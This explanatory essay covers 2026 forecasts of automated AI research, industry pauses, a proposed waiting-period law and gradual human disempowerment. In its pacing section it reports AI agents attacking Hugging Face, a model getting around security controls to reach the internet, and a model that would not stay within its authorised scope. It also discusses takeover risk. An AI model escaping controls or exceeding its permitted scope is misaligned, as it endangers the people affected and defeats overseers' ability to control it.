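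The December 2025 dates below come from 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, and the later ones from the group's own updates.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Original scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 | The same |
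| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | New forecasting methods and data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |

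These milestones are easy to confuse. The Japanese headline is about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come in 2031, but 2031 was the model's date for an automated coder, which might be poor at most other jobs. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gives yet another figure, Kokotajlo's own estimate at the time, "around 2030".

Readers who compare dates without checking the milestone will also underestimate how much the group's forecasts changed in November. In August, Eli Lifland expected an automated coder in January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. So his forecast moved earlier by more than two years.

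The 2026 dates also apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. A long pause would delay the milestones without showing that the forecast was wrong.

### How a few numbers set the date

Until August, the group's model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters using the model estimate how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must become before AI can serve as an automated coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that second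 change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added a method that uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every *d* months, the time until an automated coder arrives is

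$$T = d \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{coder}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates give a period of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, ending in May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. METR found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought they were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

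A third method used AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had chosen them.

### The November methods

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI assistance makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. By their estimate, this is five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. They then use six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

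| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent growth of AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
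| Tom Davidson's simple model | A feedback loop in software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered main model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

To make a forecast with the filtered model, the group draws many sets of values for the model's unknown quantities, simulates AI progress with each set, discards the simulations that don't show an acceleration of about 1.7 in November 2026, and takes the predicted dates from the rest. If the simulations must also show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date is later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that passed the first test.

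These six results are not independent, since several rely on Anthropic's data. The group also published the update only five days after METR's study and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The 1.7 figure is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, the acceleration due to AI would be 1.24. If AI caused less than half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, that figure would be below 1.45.

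### An event the model gave under 4%

In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. A good model will sometimes give 4% to things that happen, about one time in 25, so one such surprise doesn't refute it. But it should reduce people's trust in the model if another explanation made the result more likely. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model and gave the other 10% to an alternative under which the acceleration had a 30% chance. Their confidence in the model should fall to

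$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 55\%$$

The 90%, 10% and 30% are assumptions, but the calculation shows why filtering is risky. Filtering keeps the model's equations and uses only the small fraction of simulations that happen to match the surprise. If the equations leave out the real cause, those simulations match November for the wrong reason, and their date of February 2027 means little. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

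Others were surprised too, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have believed the AI companies' own statements months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also warns that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

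### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but speaks for himself. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a roughly one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

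He separately described the chance of people losing control of AI over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The risk would be well above 10% if developers went at full speed, according to the long extracts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a lecture that month, he compared the chance of an eventual AI takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The figures are roughly consistent, since half of one in three is about 17%.

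He changed his mind because of METR's study and AI's performance on mathematics and computer science research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called October's burst of mathematical results a warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

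Christiano says his biggest forecasting error has been to underestimate the speed of progress. In 2023 he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around the sun) at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that no estimate of takeover risk, including his own, rests on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events.

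### Panels, platforms and sceptics

Larger groups gave later dates, but most of them answered before METR's study, and their definitions differ. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting platform Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI, which must pass tests including a school mathematics exam and a video game, and another on a general system that must also assemble a model car. The Metaculus dates in the table are from July 2026.

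Ege Erdil's figures come from his debate with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Dwarkesh Patel's own forecast is in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
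| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

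The institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

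The forecasters who changed their forecasts most in November relied largely on one study, whose most important evidence Anthropic had redacted. They also know one another well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, for example, are married. Several people in such a group changing their minds at once is weaker evidence than the same number of strangers doing so.

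Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist and longtime critic of the AI field, dismissed the original scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Naam objects more specifically that real work at AI companies falls far short of influential forecasts that by 2027 AI would do tasks that take people years.

Naam and the forecasters may both be right, but about different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's test tasks. Its author had expected only a fourfold gap. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. So the length of task AI can handle varies by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the kind of work. Much of the disagreement about 2027 is about how closely AI research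 resembles the easily checked tasks.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

The 2025 scenario did well on quantities that had been growing smoothly. It predicted that time horizons would double faster than every seven months, METR's headline figure, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that April that OpenAI's next models followed this faster trend. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 with events and found events about a month behind. The forecasters later estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 raised this to between 70% and 90%. AI companies' revenue eventually exceeded the scenario's prediction.

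The group's least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, which its forecasts of superintelligence depend on most. When it graded its predictions for 2025, the speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted. The group corrected for this error shortly before new evidence pointed in the opposite direction, and by November 2026 it considered the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

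Forecasters have also underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

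### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that failures of this kind were unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he sketches a proof that runs roughly like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

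The second step needs the most support. Popper argues that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Anyone who knew today what they would discover next year would already have discovered it.

The record supports Popper's claim that the content of discoveries can't be predicted. Nobody announced in 2025 that a chain of theta lifts would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who could have explained how would have had much of the proof. But people can predict how fast a field will advance without knowing what it will discover, as chip makers did with transistor counts and AI 2027 did with time horizons. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

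His argument is stronger when the speed of AI development depends on the discoveries themselves. Whether an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 depends on how soon AI acquires good research judgement and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Neither has a long, smooth record of measurements, and this is where the group's model failed.

Popper also described the "Oedipus effect", in which a prediction helps to cause or prevent the event it predicts. Lifland and his colleagues published their forecast for 2027 together with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies pause and the predicted events don't happen, nobody will know whether the pause prevented them or the forecast was wrong.

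Even without a pause, one year without superintelligence would prove little. Suppose Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and a sceptic gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic will have given that outcome 98% and Christiano about 67%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1. If it does arrive, the evidence favours Christiano by about 17 to 1. Mowshowitz makes the same point without the arithmetic in *AI #194*, and expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the worriers were wrong.

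### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vinge's horizon is a narrower limit than Popper's, because it applies only once intelligence greater than ours exists. He predicted roughly when that would happen, but not what would follow. *AI 2027* continues its story past this point, but even its writers have little confidence in the details. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story, and says any specific goal would be unlikely.

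Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply is that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, one who is not in the running for world champion. Someone who could predict every move Kasparov would make could play as well as he does. But anyone can predict that Kasparov will win. The Elo rating system makes such predictions routinely. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

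$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

An engine rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 99%, and the formula contains nothing about how it will play.

A single measure of strength was enough to predict that the strongest chess and Go programs would beat people. But nobody could have used one to predict that KataGo, which beats the best human players, would lose to a program that amateurs can beat. People who expect a superintelligence to win any conflict are assuming that it has no such weakness, or at least none that humans would find in time.

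Yudkowsky's argument also requires knowing what the stronger player wants, which in chess is fixed by the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI knew that its agents were good at attacking software, because it was testing that skill, but it did not foresee that they would attack Hugging Face.

### AI forecasters

AI systems may be able to do some of the forecasting. In 2026 one won a seasonal cup run by Metaculus, in which people and programs give probabilities for questions whose answers will be known within months.

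People can check such a forecaster without following its reasoning. If it gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. Like checking a proof in Lean, this tests the result regardless of the method that produced it, but it requires many questions and only works once their answers are known. The forecaster could help people influence events by warning them a few weeks ahead, for example, that a type of agent is likely to get past a safeguard.

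The method is much less useful for an intelligence explosion, because there aren't a hundred past cases to score. People would have to assume that skill at forecasting elections and prices carries over to an event unlike any before. Popper's limit also applies to calculating machines, so an AI system can't predict what it or its successors will discover. An outside system wouldn't have access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's own system might, but its developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

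For long-range questions, then, people would mostly shift their trust from human forecasters to a program. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at least publish their assumptions, so a reader who thinks a current uplift of 2 is too high can enter a lower number and see how much the forecast date changes. An AI forecaster could publish its assumptions too, but people would still need a way to check whether its answer actually came from them.

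## The 2026 attempt to set the pace of AI development

When Lifland and his colleagues published their November forecast, they also called for an industry-wide pause. By then, people at the AI companies had been trying to slow development for four months. Between July and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed training several times, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and the US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps legally limited how fast anyone could improve a model.

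### From the employees' statement to Anthropic's delay

In July, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

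The first pauses followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. But the companies had no formal agreement, so any of them could speed up again at any time.

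On 6 September Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

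1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Thornhill reports in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, but that President Trump said the only control the industry needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president".

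Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models because one had got around security controls and reached the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

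Governments acted in the same week. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US announced the incident channel with China and a dialogue on AI. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

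On 30 November, Amodei announced the largest delay so far. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security was still not good enough in January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work, but that its smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

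| Step in 2026 | Binding? | Who could verify it | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | No | Nothing to verify | None directly |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, August and September | No | Mainly the companies themselves | Delayed some training, by weeks in August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | No | Anyone could see that OpenAI had not released it, but not how OpenAI used it internally | Delayed a release, not research |
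| US–China channel, September | No limit on development | No inspections announced | None directly |
| White House accord, September | No | Auditors that the companies choose | No speed limit |
| Anthropic's delay, November | No | Its embedded evaluators, if they have access to the training plans | At least six weeks for one model |

Pauses this short are hard to see in the data. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's study covered the months of the first pauses and still found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. By November OpenAI had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Development might have gone even faster without the pauses, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

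### Why a company may not slow down alone

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented under the July statement that slowing down would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A simple game shows how this can happen even if everyone involved wants a slowdown.

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, each choose to pace themselves or to race. If they make the same choice, each earns 6 from the market. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. This risk lowers each company's total by 2 if one races and by 5 if both do. All the numbers are invented. The table gives A's total first, then B's.

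| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A is better off racing either way, and so is B, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 6 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses most of the market and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

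A promise to pace changes nothing if nobody can tell whether a company is keeping it. Suppose evaluators detect secret racing with probability *q*, and a regulator then imposes a fine worth *F*. Racing pays 1 more than pacing whatever the other company does, so the fine deters both companies when

$$qF > 1$$

If evaluators catch half of all breaches, any fine above 2 is enough. If they catch none, no fine works, however large.

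Evaluators could also help without a regulator. A and B could each agree to pace for as long as the other does. If evaluators catch A cheating early enough for B to start racing too, A ends up with 1 instead of 7. On average, cheating then pays

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 7 = 7 - 6q$$

which is less than 6 when *q* is above one in six. Quite weak inspection could hold such a deal together, but only if each company expects the other to join, because pacing against a rival that races is still the worst outcome.

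Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that under his plan they would see offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they find, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Those restrictions could be a problem, because a rival can't respond to a breach it never hears about, and METR's study showed that evaluators can see important evidence that the company then keeps out of the published report.

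Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to slow down together might be breaking it. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei wants limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety.

Even so, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. A short delay may cost much less than the table suggests. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though a broker recommended them and they joined a major index that same day. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slowing down could help AI companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last.

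Companies can also gain from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If a reputation for caution is worth more than 1 in the game above, pacing becomes the better choice. Amodei admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

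### A law with a waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law, which would take the decision to slow down out of the companies' hands. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and could block a release.
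3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Regulators could extend the wait, and there would be limited exceptions for safety work.
5. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

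States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable for the harm it caused.

The fourth part deals most directly with recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. With a 90-day wait, the newest model can help for only the last 30 days of each cycle, and older models have to do the work before that. If AI later cuts the cycle to 20 days, the company always has to rely on models that are at least 90 days old. A wait of *w* days therefore limits the number of times a year that a new model can contribute to a better one:

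$$\text{rounds per year} \le \frac{365}{w}$$

That makes about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait and six with a 60-day wait. The waiting period is an artificial bottleneck, like the slow chip factory that would hold back Chalmers's speed explosion. It has little effect while development is slow but limits it more as development speeds up.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version voluntarily. That allows 26 rounds a year, so it would hardly affect a company that releases a few models a year. Amodei presents it as an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

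The rule limits the number of rounds but not how much a model improves in each one. Regulators would have to define "significantly more capable", and a company could then release a series of models that each improve slightly less than the definition requires. The safety exception could be hard to police, because research into making models reliable can also make them more useful.

OpenAI replied a few hours after Amodei's essay with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards and, at the first one, that people can still monitor the model. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence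 Control Question* (2026), OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Alignment alone would therefore not justify removing the limits.

OpenAI proposes basing the thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. A regulator would need every company to use the same text and method. Perplexity also does not measure progress from post-training, so a model could become much better at using tools without its score crossing the threshold. OpenAI does not explain what government should do or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

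### The case against pacing

Critics of a slowdown most often object that people would miss out on AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths (an assumed share), a one-year delay would lead to six million more deaths.

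A delay might also make a disaster less likely. By the same count, with about 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who takes the danger seriously would consider that a small reduction. But a delay lowers the risk only if companies use the time well and no less careful rival takes the lead. It might also cause fewer deaths than calculated, because medical researchers could keep using the existing models.

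Thornhill adds that haste can delay the benefits too, since a disaster could lead to a public backlash and far stricter rules.

The objection about rivals is mostly about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. It also cites the think tank IFP, which calculates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put the US companies about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that 13-month gap by distillation, or training a model on another model's output.

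A factor of 16 is four doublings. If every doubling of computing power counts equally, IFP's figures imply that each one adds about three months to the lead. Halving the American companies' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that the US could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. But this estimate is for a single cut. If a law kept American computing power growing more slowly than China's for years, the lead would keep shrinking.

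A slower frontier would also give Chinese companies less to copy. If US companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to train on its output, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk points out that holding back releases is not really pacing, because the models keep improving inside the companies. There is little evidence on how much distillation helps. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that holds, Chinese companies are already losing much of this help, and a US slowdown would deprive them of less. Coding, the skill that does most to speed up AI research, is harder to protect because customers can see a model's actions even when the developer hides its reasoning.

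Some critics think regulation would mainly protect the companies asking for it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that suited it. The charge returned in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. AI regulation is now a very public argument. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold, and a low one could burden start-ups and open-source developers.

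The critics have interests of their own. Jensen Huang disagrees that the industry should slow down, and he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips companies use to train new models.

Enforcement is the least settled question. A government could inspect large data centres in its own country, but Amodei concedes that an authoritarian government might sign an agreement and secretly break it. In the game above, this makes *q* very small. The US–China channel could help each side interpret an incident, but an incident report doesn't show how much computing power a company is using to improve its models.

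### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty with governing any new technology. Early on, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and refineries and engines came to rely on it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

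Amodei describes the first half of the dilemma when he explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any serious way. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to study, so extra time is more useful now.

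Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shareholders expect it to grow. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September. Even the people in charge of a slowdown would therefore struggle to work without it.

But AI in 2026 doesn't fit the dilemma exactly. A law that limits the next model takes nothing away from people who depend on the current one. It is more like stopping refineries from adding a new chemical to petrol than removing the lead. Also, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they need enormous numbers of chips, so governments know which ones to watch. Both advantages may be temporary. Customers and armies will come to depend on each new model soon after its release, and cheaper training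 would let more companies reach the same level.

Faster development also leaves less time between learning about a danger and becoming dependent on the technology. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. A waiting period fits this advice well, because a regulator who finds it unnecessary can shorten it, losing only some time.

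### Handing the steering to AI

If people are too slow to steer AI development, an aligned AI system might do it for them. It could read every test result and respond within seconds. Unlike an automatic trading halt, it would choose its own rules as well as apply them.

In November, leaders at other AI companies objected to a view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that people should eventually leave some decisions to superintelligent systems (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that people should not give up self-determination even for faster or better decisions, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance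 by AI". He had been less clear in late 2024, when he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to people.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates whether machines should govern people from how much work they should do unsupervised. Amodei makes the same distinction, and designing a cancer drug is one of his examples of ordinary work. Setting the pace of AI development falls between the two, because deciding when to train the next model looks like a technical job but affects how long everyone else has to prepare.

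In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to later, more capable AI. They make exceptions for problems that arrive before such systems exist and for opportunities that disappear early. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power before anyone has an AI system that is both trustworthy and able to prevent it. Countries may also find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none knows which will be ahead. A later AI system might design a fairer agreement, but the leading country would by then have less reason to sign it.

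How fast to develop AI is also an early decision, because it determines how much testing the first very capable systems get. People can safely hand a decision to an AI system only if they have good reason to trust it before the decision is due. Faster research brings capable systems sooner, but it may not bring good reason to trust them sooner, since testing takes time and OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they improve. Slowing development now could therefore make it safer to delegate decisions to AI later.

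People also cannot determine whether a system is trustworthy by asking it. They could use older, weaker models to check it, but would then have to judge whether those models can recognise the newer system's mistakes.

People could start by delegating only the power to slow AI development. A regulator might let an AI system lengthen the waiting period when test results look bad, while only people could shorten it. If the system were wrong, or had goals of its own, it could waste months of research, but it could not use this power to speed up the development of its successor.

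## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

A regulator that lets an AI system lengthen a waiting period has decided to delegate and can reverse that decision. Most delegation is more casual. A firm replaces its accounts staff with AI, or a ministry asks a model to draft a regulation, each for a good reason. Millions of such choices could add up to gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that nobody intended.

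Kulveit and colleagues give the best-known version of the argument in *Position*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument has four steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
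2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, the systems no longer need people. Deliberate acts lose force too, since someone without a wage has less to spend, and a striker whom a machine can replace has nothing to withhold.
4. The systems may then drift away from what people want. Where they already reward something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

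The dependence in the second step is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Both rulers depended on people who could refuse them, but a ruler with automated soldiers and revenue from automated firms would not.

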